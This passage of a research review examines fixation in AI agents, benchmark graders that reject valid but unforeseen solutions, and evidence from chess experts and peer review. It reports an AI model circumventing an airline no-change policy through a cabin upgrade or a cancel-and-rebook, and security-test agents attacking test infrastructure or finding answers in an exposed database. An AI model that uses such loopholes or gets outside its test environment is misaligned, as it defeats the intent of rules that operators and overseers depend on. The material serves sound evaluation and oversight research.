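An agent can also come across a better approach and not use it. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) put a complete solution to each task where the agent was likely to find it. For two programming benchmarks, the solution was in a file named "solution.sh" in the working folder. For AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks such as managing email, it was available through a command described as returning the complete solution.

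The table gives the range across gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7 and a specially trained version of Cohere's Command A Reasoning. An agent "used" a solution if it opened, ran or requested it.

| Benchmark | Runs in which the agent saw the solution (%) | Runs in which it used the solution (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81 | 37–50 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 53–98 | 6–17 |
| AppWorld | Over 90 | Under 7 |

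The agents often needed the help. Without a planted solution file, gpt-oss-120b solved 44.5% of the Terminal-Bench tasks in a single attempt. It solved 55.9% when the file was available and 81.7% when the prompt told it to run the file. It could evidently use the solution, which meets one of the requirements for a test of fixation. The same task with and without the file also makes a good matched pair.

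#### Did the agents suspect a trap?

Engländer and colleagues had a judging model read what two of the agents wrote after seeing a solution and not using it. The judge found no case where the agent expressed suspicion, though a sensible agent might distrust a file labelled as the answer. In most cases the agent either never mentioned the solution or mentioned it and moved on. An agent may have had a reason it didn't write down, such as training that discouraged it from using ready-made answers. But gpt-oss-120b used the solutions more often when it reasoned more, in 11% of Terminal-Bench runs at the lowest reasoning setting and 37% at the highest, and changing the file's name made little difference.

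Agents used planted solutions most when prompted to investigate every file they found, and this prompt also gave the best results on the original tasks. Adding a dedicated editing tool reduced the use of planted solutions on SWE-Bench, even though it raised overall success.

Training on a narrow set of tasks had a similar effect. A model trained on AppWorld solved more AppWorld tasks in one attempt than a model with broader training (44% against 35%). But in ten attempts, it used a planted solution at least once on only 27% of tasks, against 42% for the more broadly trained model. A specialised attacker might likewise score well on standard attacks but overlook an unexpected opening. Confirming this would require a test on actual attackers.

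Reports from security tests seem to contradict Engländer and colleagues. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, an attacking agent that couldn't reach its intended targets attacked the test's own infrastructure instead. Wiz Research and Irregular describe an agent that ran out of approaches to try, explored its test environment and found the answer in a database that testers had left open by mistake.

Both of those agents had run out of ordinary options, whereas Engländer's agents could always continue with theirs. Perhaps agents notice unexpected methods mainly when the usual one is blocked, much as people in the water-jar experiments found the short method once the long one failed. Nobody seems to have tested this directly, but one could plant the same information in two versions of a task and block the usual method in only one.

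### Gains from better elicitation

If simple changes to a test greatly improve a model's results, the earlier results understated what it could do. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates how long a cybersecurity task can be, in hours of a skilled person's work, before a model's success rate falls below 80%. For the best models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased this estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. The 14-hour figure is uncertain because the longest task in the set takes 12 hours, as AISI states elsewhere.

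The token budget also affects comparisons between model versions. Newer models gained more from extra tokens, so progress over the past year looks about 60% faster with the larger budget. This bias runs in the opposite direction to the bias from using a single long run instead of several fresh starts. Averages can also hide setbacks. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on about 10% to 30% of tasks.

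Most of these gains are weak evidence about fixation, since a longer task may just need more steps. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Some of those runs may have recovered from a bad approach, and others may have been making steady progress. Distinguishing the two would require reading the records of the runs.

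Bringing in more people can help too. In *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, Petrov and Volkov (2025) opened two hacking competitions to teams that had built AI agents. The AI teams ranked in the top 5% at an event with about 400 teams and in the top 10% at one with about 8,000. The prizes totaled $7,500. Petrov and Volkov argue that some earlier in-house evaluations greatly underestimated such agents.

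The software around a model can make a similar difference. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* describes a test on a university network with about 8,000 computers. ARTEMIS, a new system that divides the work among several agents, outperformed nine of the ten professionals, while existing agent systems did worse than most of the professionals. Testers who had tried only the existing systems would have underestimated how well agents can perform relative to people.

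It isn't clear when to stop looking for improvements. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that there will always be some way to raise a model's performance further. It considers putting in more effort than a real attacker would, but judges this probably too conservative.

### Test designs that would detect fixation

#### Matched pairs

Testers could build two versions of a target that differ only in whether the attacker's usual approach works. A simpler approach would work in both. If the attacker succeeds only on the version where its usual approach works, it may be fixated. A separate attempt with a hint would show whether it could have used the simpler approach.

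The main drawback of matched pairs is the work of building and checking them. Jang and colleagues had to reject most of their altered mathematics problems, and working software systems may be even harder to alter cleanly. Matched pairs also test only the habits their designers thought of, so a habit the designers share with the attacker would go unnoticed.

#### Fresh starts

To detect a habit formed during a session, testers can wait until an attacker stalls, then compare letting it continue with starting a new attacker that has no history and the same remaining budget. If the new attacker succeeds more often, the earlier work was probably hindering the first one. Testers could also give another group of new attackers a short list of the approaches that failed, to see whether a summary helps or creates a new habit.

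About 170 runs in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 35% to 50%. AISI's runs of up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average, so the two groups would cost around $3,400. Rare approaches cost far more to find. If the attacker picks the workable approach once in 1,000 starts, testers need about 3,000 starts for a 95% chance of seeing it, which would cost about $30,000 at the same price per run.

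Testers must also restore the target and delete any memory between runs. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a model that saved time and money by building on the progress another model had left behind. Such a run would look like a success from a fresh start. Even if every fresh start fails, the cause may be a habit from training, so fresh starts alone can't show that the target is safe.

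#### Attackers of different origin

Attackers from different developers are more likely to have different trained-in habits. Testers can compare which weaknesses each one finds and make a rough estimate of the total:

total ≈ (found by the first × found by the second) / found by both

If one attacker finds 10 weaknesses, another finds 8 and they have 4 in common, the estimated total is 20 (10 × 8 / 4). The formula assumes that finding a weakness with one attacker makes it no more likely that the other will find it. Shared habits break this assumption and make the estimate too low. For example, the models tested by Wiz Research and Irregular all solved the same nine of the ten challenges, so the estimate from any two of them would be nine.

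So models from different companies may not differ enough, especially if they run in the same software. Changing how the agents work together may be an easier way to add variety. PentesterLab (2026) summarises a comparison in which agents that coordinated their own search and agents assigned to fixed parts of the code found surprisingly few of the same bugs. Testers should also run each attacker alone several times, because a gain from using two attackers could come simply from making more attempts.

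#### Mixed teams of people and models

People could suggest approaches before they see what the models have tried, since someone who has just read 500 steps of a failed attack may start thinking along the same lines. The models could then test each suggestion at length. Later, people could read the records of stalled runs and propose a change of direction.

A fair test would compare people alone, models alone and mixed teams at equal cost, with each group starting on an untouched copy of the target. This is the most expensive design. Skilled testers cost far more per hour than models, and because they remember a target, each can attempt it only once, so the test needs many people or many targets. Individual skill also varies a lot, and given the ARTEMIS result, one can't assume that every professional added to a team will improve the search. Recording who first proposed each successful approach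 would at least show whether the people had broadened the search or only sped it up.

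## Graders that reject valid but unforeseen solutions

A test can record a failure even when a model finds a valid but unexpected solution. The grader, which scores answers automatically, may be an answer key, a test suite or a judging model. Its author usually has one solution in mind and bases the criteria for a correct answer on it. Fascendini and colleagues discovered other valid answers to some of their riddles by reading the responses, a step that automatic grading skips.

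In programming benchmarks, the solution the author has in mind is often the original bug fix. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that programmers write the tests in a pull request (a proposed change to shared code) to validate that specific change. Benchmark developers then use the same tests to grade every other fix.

Marking schemes in mathematics can similarly be limited to the official solution's approach. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes the MathArena platform, which has instructions for turning an official solution into a marking scheme. The instructions are to treat the official solution as authoritative and to include a second approach only if that solution allows one.

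### The airline booking

τ²-bench, a benchmark from the company Sierra, tests agents on simulated customer service. In its airline tasks, an agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up and changes bookings, and must follow a written policy. The policy prohibits changes to basic economy flights, so the grading rubric expected the agent to refuse when a customer asked for one.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 describes how the model made such changes anyway. The policy let all passengers change cabin, including those in basic economy, but only passengers in other classes could change flights. The model therefore upgraded the customer to a higher cabin, charged the difference, and then changed the flights. It sometimes considered moving the customer back to the cheaper cabin afterwards. In other conversations, it cancelled the booking and made a new one, reasoning that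 this was not a "modification".

Nobody had told the model to look for loopholes, and the behaviour persisted in several versions during development. Anthropic suggests empathy drove it. When one customer needed to reschedule after a death in the family, the model's reasoning included "This is heartbreaking", although written reasoning is limited evidence of a motive.

The rubric counted these solutions as failures. *Veritas* (2026), a study of how to check agents' work, shows how crudely refusals can be graded. In 24 airline tasks from τ²-bench, the reference solution changes nothing in the database, and the verifier can't distinguish a correct run from one in which the agent does nothing.

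Anthropic made a corrected version of the airline tasks and sent the fixes to the benchmark's developers. The table gives each model's score as a percentage.

| Model | Original tasks | Corrected tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1 | 87.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0 | 77.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 63.0 | 77.9 |

Opus 4.5 looked no better than Sonnet 4.5 on the original tasks but was about 10 points ahead on the corrected ones. The corrections also fixed other faults, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the loopholes. Anthropic advises against using the original section to compare models or measure how well they follow policies.

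#### Legitimate solution or evasion?

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* calls the cabin upgrade "insightful (and legitimate)" and says it failed only because the benchmark's developers had not anticipated it. The policy explicitly allowed both steps, and the customer paid for the upgrade. But the system card says the policy was designed to prevent this outcome, and describes a gap between following the letter and the spirit of instructions. The announcement also says that in other contexts, clever ways around a constraint could count as reward hacking, in which a model games its rules or objectives.

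If the customer stays in the higher cabin, they have paid the price of a changeable ticket, and the airline may not object. But if the customer returns to basic economy and gets the difference back, the airline has in effect changed a basic economy ticket for free, which the rule seems meant to prevent. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, Zvi Mowshowitz asks whom the model is supposed to be aligned to. The customer and the airline could reasonably judge the same booking differently.

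Anthropic found that the behaviour stopped when the policy explicitly stated that its aim was to prevent any route to a modification. The model could follow the stricter rule once it was explicit, which supports the view that the original policy was unclear. However, a careful human employee might have guessed the policy's purpose and asked a supervisor before using the loophole.

A single pass or fail loses information that a red team needs. Failing a model that planned a route through several rules makes it look like one that simply broke a rule, while passing it hides its willingness to get around a restriction. Testers could record separately whether the model achieved the outcome and whether its route respected the policy's purpose. An overseer would still have to judge the route, but the score would show whether the model achieved the outcome.

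### Ordinary mistakes in the airline tasks

Many other faults in the airline tasks were unrelated to creative solutions. *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a leaderboard page from Princeton University, reports that 24 of the 50 tasks in the benchmark's first version have known problems in their grading or specification. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found faults in 25 of the same 50 tasks.

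| Fault | Number of tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict with the policy | 9 | The key requires a cancellation that the policy forbids |
| Ambiguous instructions | 8 | The customer doesn't specify which reservation to cancel |
| Database or grading error | 8 | The key and the booking system give different dates of birth |

Only the eight ambiguous tasks resemble the rejection of an unforeseen solution. Other errors, such as a wrong date of birth, can make a conventional answer fail as easily as an original one. Judging by Kirgis and colleagues' short descriptions, three of the eight went wrong because the simulated customer strayed from the intended conversation. That leaves about five of the 25 in which the task's writer seems to have missed another valid reading.

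Removing the 25 tasks roughly doubled the average score of 13 models, from 20.8% to 40.0%. The score estimates how often a model would succeed in all five of five attempts at a task. These averages imply that the models scored only about 1.6% on the faulty tasks:

(50 × 20.8 − 25 × 40.0) / 25 = 1.6

This is partly because Kirgis and colleagues began by looking for tasks with success rates below 5%. They then checked the tasks by hand, so they didn't judge any task faulty on its low score alone.

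Auditors also disagree about which tasks are faulty. An Amazon team had earlier flagged 24, presumably the ones in the leaderboard's warning, but only 20 of these were among the 25 that Kirgis and colleagues identified. GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33 when asked to do the same. Models can evidently help find suspicious tasks, but removing every task they flag would discard many that people consider sound.

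### Software tests that demand one particular fix

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from public Python projects. A model receives a description of a bug or missing feature and must change the code so that it passes tests the model can't see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six software engineers independently reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138.

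| Fault | Share of audited problems (%) | Number of problems |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require details of one implementation | 35.5 | 49 |
| Tests check for features the description omits | 18.8 | 26 |
| Other | 5.1 | 7 |

The faults in the first row cause graders to reject valid but unforeseen solutions. In one problem, a tool that draws diagrams of programs ignored Python's type hints. The original programmer's fix included a new function named "get_annotation", which the tests import by name. The problem description never mentions that name, so a working fix that gives the function another name fails before the tests can check whether the fix works.

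The second row involves a different error, in which the tests require more than the task describes. For example, one problem describes a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests also cover two other bugs that the original programmer fixed at the same time. A model that fixes only the described bug fails because of this omission, not because its method was unusual.

The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI selected because o3, a strong model, had trouble with them. The 49 problems with overly specific tests make up about 10% of the full 500. That is a minimum, because the remaining problems may also have overly specific tests, though tests that o3 consistently passed can't have been impossible to satisfy.

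Tests that require details missing from the problem description can also fail a model that works out its own fix while passing one that remembers the original. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't specify, and in its reasoning, the model recalled it from the software's release history.

Training a model with tests that reject valid solutions could encourage fixation, because reinforcement learning would discourage valid alternatives. *Arctic-SWE* (2026), a project on training coding agents, describes a task about a help message that omitted an option. A fix that added the option earned zero reward because the test required the function to return the message instead of printing it. Arctic-SWE screens out tests like this.

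#### Why repairs are difficult

OpenAI had known about the problem for years. Its *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* acknowledged that the original benchmark's tests were often too specific. Three experts had reviewed each of 1,699 problems to choose the 500 in SWE-bench Verified, but dozens of overly specific tests still got through. OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after a later audit estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken. Some of the broken tasks had tests that were too strict, and others had tests that let incomplete fixes pass.

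Making tests stricter so that they catch more wrong fixes can also make them reject more correct ones. *SWE-ABS* (2026) adds tests to SWE-bench Verified to catch wrong fixes that the existing tests accept. According to the review *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the SWE-ABS developers found that their new tests depended on the reference fix in 53 of the 500 tasks. They revised or removed those tests before the main evaluation, in which the new suite rejected 2,184 of 11,041 fixes that had previously passed. Some of the rejected fixes could still be correct. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) uses a better check: it runs each test suite on several correct and several incorrect fixes instead of a single reference fix.

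Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends grading what an agent produced rather than the steps it took, because agents regularly find valid approaches that test designers didn't anticipate. This would solve the "get_annotation" problem but not the airline case, where everyone agrees on the result and the dispute is about how the agent reached it.

Anthropic also warns that when a frontier model fails every one of many attempts at a task, the task is usually broken. But the failure could also come from a habit that models share, as in the web security challenge that models from three companies all attacked in the same wrong place. Reading the records of the attempts is the obvious way to find out which explanation is right.

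A large rise in scores after a benchmark is repaired doesn't prove that its grader had been rejecting unusual solutions. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce scientific results, Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 42% to 95%. One fault was that the grader marked 96.12 wrong when the key gave 96.124991…, which is a rounding problem rather than an unusual solution. The repairs also included different software around the model, and *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* attributes much of the gain to that software.

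### Judging models and unusual solutions

A judging model could in principle accept a valid solution that no test or marking scheme lists, but it may rely too heavily on the reference solution in its prompt. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,151 physics questions from schools and universities. Five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, marked answers with no reference solution, with the official solution and with a deliberately false one.

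The models deferred to whatever reference they received, so their marks were more accurate with the official solutions and less accurate with the false ones. The models still ranked the answers in much the same order. A correct answer conflicts with a false reference, so the result suggests that judging models may not overrule a bad reference. It doesn't show how they treat a correct answer when the reference is also correct but uses another method.

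*QEDBENCH* (2026) comes closer to testing unexpected answers. Some of its university-level problems asked for a proof of a false statement, so the right response was to refute it. Judging models took marks off solvers who did this. Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview gave one such refutation 0.9 out of 1, deducting marks because the prompt probably expected a proof. On another false statement, nearly every frontier judge gave 0.9 to invented proofs that human graders had marked zero. These examples don't show how often judges make such errors.

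A grader can agree closely with human experts overall and still reject valid solutions that use unusual methods. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), an automatic grader's average marks for 14 models correlated with those of human experts at 0.96 on basic problems and 0.93 on advanced ones. If only a few proofs use an unusual method, a grader could mark all of them down without changing the averages much.

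Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, found that none of 20 models agreed with expert marks as closely as two experts agreed with each other. But they made their 48 test proofs by inserting errors into official solutions, so the test provides little evidence about how well models grade unfamiliar methods.

Taking the reference away isn't a good remedy. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) describes a proof with a critical flaw that received 7 points from a judge without a reference or marking scheme and 1 point from a judge with them. It may be better to tell the judge how to grade other methods. The grading prompt in *QED-Nano* (2026) instructs the judge to match the steps of a different valid proof to the parts of the marking scheme that play the same logical role. *RefGrader* (2025) is stricter and gives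 no points for an incomplete alternative step, even if its main idea is correct.

Nobody seems to have published a direct test of whether judging models mark down correct but unusual solutions. A test could use problems with two valid proofs, one standard and one unusual, and have a judge mark both proofs twice, once with the standard proof as the reference and once with the unusual one. If each proof loses marks when the other is the reference, the judge is rewarding similarity to the reference. If the unusual proof scores lower whichever proof is the reference, the judge is biased towards the standard method.

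#### Judging whether an idea is new

Testers might instead ask a judging model to pick out unusual solutions for people to check. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, an October 2026 study, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues give reasons to doubt that this would work reliably. They tested six models on research ideas from a machine-learning conference, choosing ones that reviewers had clearly praised as original or criticised as unoriginal, and on ideas generated by an older model.

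When judges had to choose the more novel of two ideas, telling them that reviewers had found one novel and the other not could reverse a judge's verdict on more than half of the pairs. It could also shift accuracy by over 50 percentage points, sometimes to below chance. Judgments of single ideas were also unstable. Removing a warning against trivial contributions raised GPT-5.4's score on the human-written ideas from 66.6 to 76.6 and lowered Claude Opus 4.6's from 80.5 to 73.9. Looking up related work and reasoning for longer helped little.

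These judges were rating novelty, so the results don't show that they would reject correct solutions. The results do make it risky to rely on a single prompt to find unusual solutions. They are also a reason to be cautious about GPT-5's novelty ratings of Kaggle solutions, although GPT-5 had similar human solutions for comparison in that task.

### What machine-checked proofs solve

In mathematics, a program can check a proof without a reference solution. In a proof assistant such as Lean, the solver writes the statement and the proof in a formal language. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the definitions, the axioms and results already proved. A valid proof passes even if its method is unexpected or inelegant, or if it is ten times longer than necessary.

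This would also have prevented the worst errors in QEDBENCH. The kernel would reject an invented proof of a false statement, and it would accept a valid refutation if the solver stated it as a theorem.

People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. Suppose someone wants a theorem about even numbers but accidentally assumes that the number is both even and odd. No such number exists, so any conclusion follows, and the kernel will accept a correct proof of a worthless theorem. The kernel also doesn't check whether a result is important, its method is new, or its proof helps anyone understand the problem. The Jacobian counterexample passed a formal check while mathematicians were still looking for a good explanation of why it works.

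Outside mathematics, writing the statement is often the hardest part. A programmer could turn the airline's policy into formal rules and have a computer check every booking. If the rules followed the policy's wording exactly, the computer would approve the cabin upgrade followed by the change of flights, because the policy permits each step. Someone at the airline would still have to decide whether to allow the combination.

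## Do human experts misjudge unfamiliar solutions?

When no program can check a solution, a human expert often checks it instead. An expert who knows one good method might reject a valid alternative, much as people in Luchins's experiment overlooked the short formula. There is good evidence that experts miss better solutions when they are solving a problem themselves, but less evidence that they misjudge a better solution when someone else shows it to them.

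### Chess masters and the smothered mate

Chess is useful for studying experts because players have numerical ratings based on their results, with an average of 1,500 and a standard deviation of 200. In *Inflexibility of experts*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) showed strong players a position in which White could force checkmate in two ways. One was the smothered mate, a famous five-move sequence in which White sacrifices the queen so that one of Black's own pieces blocks the king's escape. The other was less familiar but took only three moves. The players had to find the shortest win while thinking aloud, with no time limit.

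This position is a critical problem. Players who missed the three-move mate then saw an extinction problem, which was the same position with one black bishop moved to a square where it prevented the smothered mate but not the three-move mate. Another 24 weaker players saw only this second position. The last two columns give the percentage of each group that found the three-move mate.

| Players | Number of players | Standard deviations above average | Both mates possible | Only the three-move mate possible |
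|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters | 6 | 5.5 | 100 | – |
| International Masters | 6 | 5 | 50 | 100 |
| Masters | 11 | 4 | 18 | 100 |
| Candidate Masters | 11 | 3 | 0 | 100 |
| Class A | 8 | 2 | – | 63 |
| Class B | 8 | 1 | – | 13 |
| Class C | 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

Bilalić and colleagues concluded that seeing the familiar smothered mate lowered experts' performance to that of players about three standard deviations weaker. For example, International Masters did about as well with that mate available as Class A players did without it. The groups were small, though, and Candidate Masters and average players both scored 0%, so comparing them can't show how large the loss was.

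A second experiment with different players is better evidence for the size of the effect. Players had to find the best move in four positions with more ordinary tactics. International Masters and Grandmasters found it 92% of the time, Masters 69% and Candidate Masters 35%. Weaker players who saw versions without the familiar move scored 91%, 66% and 47%, so the familiar move again lowered performance by roughly three standard deviations. On a fifth, easier position, every expert found the best move despite the familiar one.

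In both experiments, every expert who missed the better solution found it once the familiar one no longer worked, so lack of ability can't explain the failures. Greater skill also made fixation less likely, partly because the strongest players often saw the best move immediately. When they didn't, they still found it in 11 of 12 cases on three of the positions, compared with 13 of 24 for Masters and 11 of 32 for Candidate Masters.

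### Where the players looked

After spotting the smothered mate, all the players in the first experiment said they were looking for a shorter solution. To check such reports, the same researchers recorded the eye movements of new groups of Candidate Masters in *Why good thoughts block better ones* (2008). Players who could see the smothered mate kept looking at the squares involved in it while they reported searching for a better solution. None of them found the three-move mate, but everyone in a second group, which saw only the position without the smothered mate, found it.

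In *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2010), chess players who had first seen the familiar smothered mate took 78 seconds to solve a changed position in which the mate no longer worked, compared with 37 seconds for players who had not seen it. When experts sincerely say they considered the alternatives, their word is therefore weak evidence that they did.

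In *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, Sheridan and Reingold (2013) put the familiar move and the best move in different parts of the board, which made it easier to tell which one a player was considering. They tested 17 experts and 17 unrated club players. In one position the familiar move was good but not the best, and eight players in each group chose it. The experts who chose it kept looking back at that part of the board, while those who found the best move gradually looked away from it.

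The equal numbers may not contradict the finding that skill protects against fixation, because the experts chose better moves overall, and a club player who avoided the familiar move may have played another inferior one. In three other positions the familiar move was a blunder, and no expert chose it. Experts evidently give up a familiar idea when they can see that it fails. But an overseer's preferred method usually works, so nothing prompts the overseer to look for another.

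### Finding a solution and judging one

A strong player can confirm a three-move mate within seconds of seeing it but may still overestimate how many others would find it. Bilalić and colleagues showed both mates to 12 other experts and asked them to predict how many players would find the shorter one. They predicted 86% of International Masters, 74% of Masters and 59% of Candidate Masters, and one said that no Master would miss it. The true figures were 50%, 18% and 0%.

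These experts apparently had no trouble accepting the unfamiliar solution, but they greatly underestimated how hard it was to find. Red teams could make the same mistake. Someone who learns of a successful attack afterwards may think that any competent tester would have found it, and so put too much trust in earlier tests that found nothing.

A third chess experiment comes closer to testing judgment. It gave three similar positions to 12 specialists in one opening. In the first position, a standard plan was correct. In the second, a bishop stood on a different square and the plan was bad. All 12 players solved both. In the third, the bishop stayed on that square but a knight was also moved, which made the plan good again. Four of the five Grandmasters chose the plan, but none of the seven other players did.

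Most of the players had mentioned the right plan but wrongly dismissed it. The bishop's placement had been a valid reason to reject the plan a few minutes earlier, and they apparently gave it too much weight after the rest of the position had changed. An overseer who knows why an approach normally fails could make the same mistake. Still, this was a single position, and the players were evaluating their own ideas rather than someone else's complete solution.

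### Does knowledge make people rigid?

In *Expertise as mental set*, Wiley (1998) argued that knowledge of a subject can confine a search to the wrong area. Participants saw three words and had to find a fourth that formed a phrase with each. For "plate", "broken" and "shot", the answer is "glass". Baseball fans are likely to think first of "home", which goes with "plate" and "broken" but not with "shot".

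*Negative Effects of Domain Knowledge on Creative Problem Solving* (Wiley, 1997), an earlier report of the research, gives results for 24 students. Those who knew more about baseball and those who knew less both solved 50% of the neutral puzzles. On the misleading ones, the more knowledgeable students solved 15% and the others solved 40%. But a student needed only 15 correct answers out of 45 on a baseball quiz to count as highly knowledgeable. Bilalić and colleagues also object that knowing about baseball doesn't make someone an expert at word puzzles.

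Another well-known result did not replicate. A 1995 study found that waitresses and bartenders were worse than other people at judging the angle of the water's surface in a tilted container. Bilalić and colleagues note that a more controlled replication in 1997 found that experienced people did better. Experience therefore doesn't reliably make people rigid, even on tasks that seem designed to reveal rigidity.

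#### Premature closure in medicine

Premature closure means accepting a diagnosis before considering other reasonable possibilities. It resembles the chess players' behaviour, and Bilalić and colleagues suggest that the same mechanism may cause both. They cite a book by the physician Jerome Groopman on how doctors miss facts that conflict with their first opinion, and research showing that experts who find one abnormality on a chest X-ray tend to miss others.

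A radiologist who stops after the first abnormality may have ended the search too early without being fixated on a method. The physicians' errors on Kim and colleagues' misleading medical questions are also hard to interpret, because the questions had no matched versions for comparison. Neither result shows how doctors respond when a colleague or a model proposes an unusual but correct diagnosis. They might recognise that it is correct as soon as they hear it.

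### How reviewers respond to novel work

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, worked with an American medical school to turn a real funding competition into an experiment on how scientists judge other people's grant proposals. They randomly assigned 15 of the 150 proposals to each of 142 researchers, who scored them out of 10. Reviewers and applicants did not know each other's identities.

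Boudreau and colleagues measured a proposal's novelty as the share of its pairs of standard medical keywords that had never appeared together in earlier publications. They estimated that the most novel proposal would score 2.67 points lower than the least novel one, other things being equal. Scores rose with small amounts of novelty, then fell for the most novel fifth of proposals. *Evaluating Novelty* (2017), a study of how organisations choose research projects, similarly argues that intermediate levels of novelty do best.

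The estimate of 2.67 points depends heavily on statistical adjustments for the proposal's topic, its format and the applicant's record. Without them, the difference was only 0.25 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Boudreau and colleagues argue that adding further controls left the result stable. But they could not assign novelty at random, and they acknowledge that highly novel proposals may be less promising on average. If so, the lower scores could be correct.

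Reviewers were randomly assigned to proposals, so the effect of their expertise is more certain. Reviewers whose own work was closest to a proposal scored it about one point lower than those whose work was furthest away. The specialists may have noticed real faults that outsiders missed, so replacing them with outsiders would probably raise the scores of unfamiliar ideas but would not necessarily make those scores more accurate.

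#### Evidence from journals

*Is novel research worth doing?* (Teplitskiy, Peng et al., 2022) found no bias against novelty at 49 scientific journals. The study analysed more than 27,000 submissions and measured each paper's novelty by how unusual its combinations of cited journals were. Papers in the most novel fifth were 5.9 percentage points more likely to be accepted than those in the least novel fifth; the average acceptance rate was 32%. Reviewers' recommendations were not strongly related to novelty in the combined data, but slightly favoured it in physics.

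The journals also favoured papers whose references were mostly conventional, by a larger margin of 19.9 points. A paper can score highly on both measures if it makes a few unusual connections within an established literature. Neither study measured whether the method was unfamiliar to the reviewer, so a paper with a strange argument and ordinary references would have counted as conventional.

Reviewers can also check less in a proposal than in a paper. They have to judge a proposal before anyone has done the work, whereas a paper contains results that might persuade a sceptic. A finished proof or a working attack is more like a paper in this respect. An AI system's suggestion for a research direction is more like a proposal, so any bias against novelty is probably stronger there.

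### Reactions to solutions from machines

The best-known case of experts facing an unfamiliar machine solution comes from the board game Go. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. On move 37 of the second game, which AlphaGo won, it placed a stone where professionals would normally avoid playing at that stage. AlphaGo had estimated that a human would play the move about one time in 10,000. One commentator initially took it for a mistake. Fan Hui, a professional who had lost to an earlier version of AlphaGo, also found it strange but soon came to admire it.

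Move 37 surprised experts, but they changed their minds quickly, so it doesn't show lasting misjudgment. Knowing that AlphaGo had won the first game also gave them a reason to look again. In the fourth game, AlphaGo responded to an unexpected move by Lee with several strange moves that really were mistakes, and it lost. Anyone who had concluded from move 37 that the program's strange moves were brilliant would have misjudged these.

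In 2026, mathematicians accepted the AI disproof of the unit distance conjecture, even though most experts had expected the conjecture to be true. Readers can check each step of a proof without first believing its conclusion. But if experts wrongly reject a correct AI solution, it may never become known, so published successes can't show how often experts make this mistake.

The claim that overseers would reject sound AI solutions because the methods are unfamiliar rests mainly on analogy. The chess experiments show that players fixate on familiar solutions when they are solving problems themselves. The research on reviewers covers how they judge work by people, and its results are mixed. Neither can be used to estimate how often an overseer would reject a correct but unusual solution from a model.

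### Accepting a persuasive but wrong solution

An overseer can also make the opposite error and approve a wrong solution, and human review is a weak safeguard against this. *Peer Review in PLoS Medicine* (2007), written by a medical journal's editors, noted scant objective evidence that reviewers catch even errors that researchers plant to test them.

AI could make both errors more likely. *Innovating with Generative AI* (De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators tend to be biased against original ideas, but that fluent AI writing can raise an idea's score whatever its quality. It recommends putting all ideas into a common format and hiding who or what produced them before scoring. The paper proposes a framework based on earlier research and does not test overseers.

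Telling overseers to be open-minded to counter fixation could simply make them accept more solutions of every kind. The table illustrates this with invented numbers. The last column assumes 100 unfamiliar solutions, 20 of them correct.

| Overseer | Correct solutions rejected (%) | Wrong solutions accepted (%) | Solutions accepted from the batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 40 | 10 | 12 correct, 8 wrong |
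| Urged to be open-minded | 20 | 25 | 16 correct, 20 wrong |
| Given a better way to check | 20 | 10 | 16 correct, 8 wrong |

The open-minded overseer rejects half as many correct solutions as the cautious one, but most of the solutions this overseer accepts are wrong. Signal detection theory, a standard way to analyse such judgments, separates a person's ability to tell right from wrong from their willingness to say yes. It measures the ability as

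d′ = z(share of correct solutions accepted) − z(share of wrong solutions accepted)

where z converts a percentage into standard deviations on a normal curve. For the cautious overseer, this is z(60%) − z(10%), or 0.25 + 1.28 ≈ 1.5. For the open-minded overseer, it is z(80%) − z(25%), or 0.84 + 0.67 ≈ 1.5. The instruction has changed only the willingness to say yes. A better way to check, such as a test the overseer can run, raises d′ to about 2.1.

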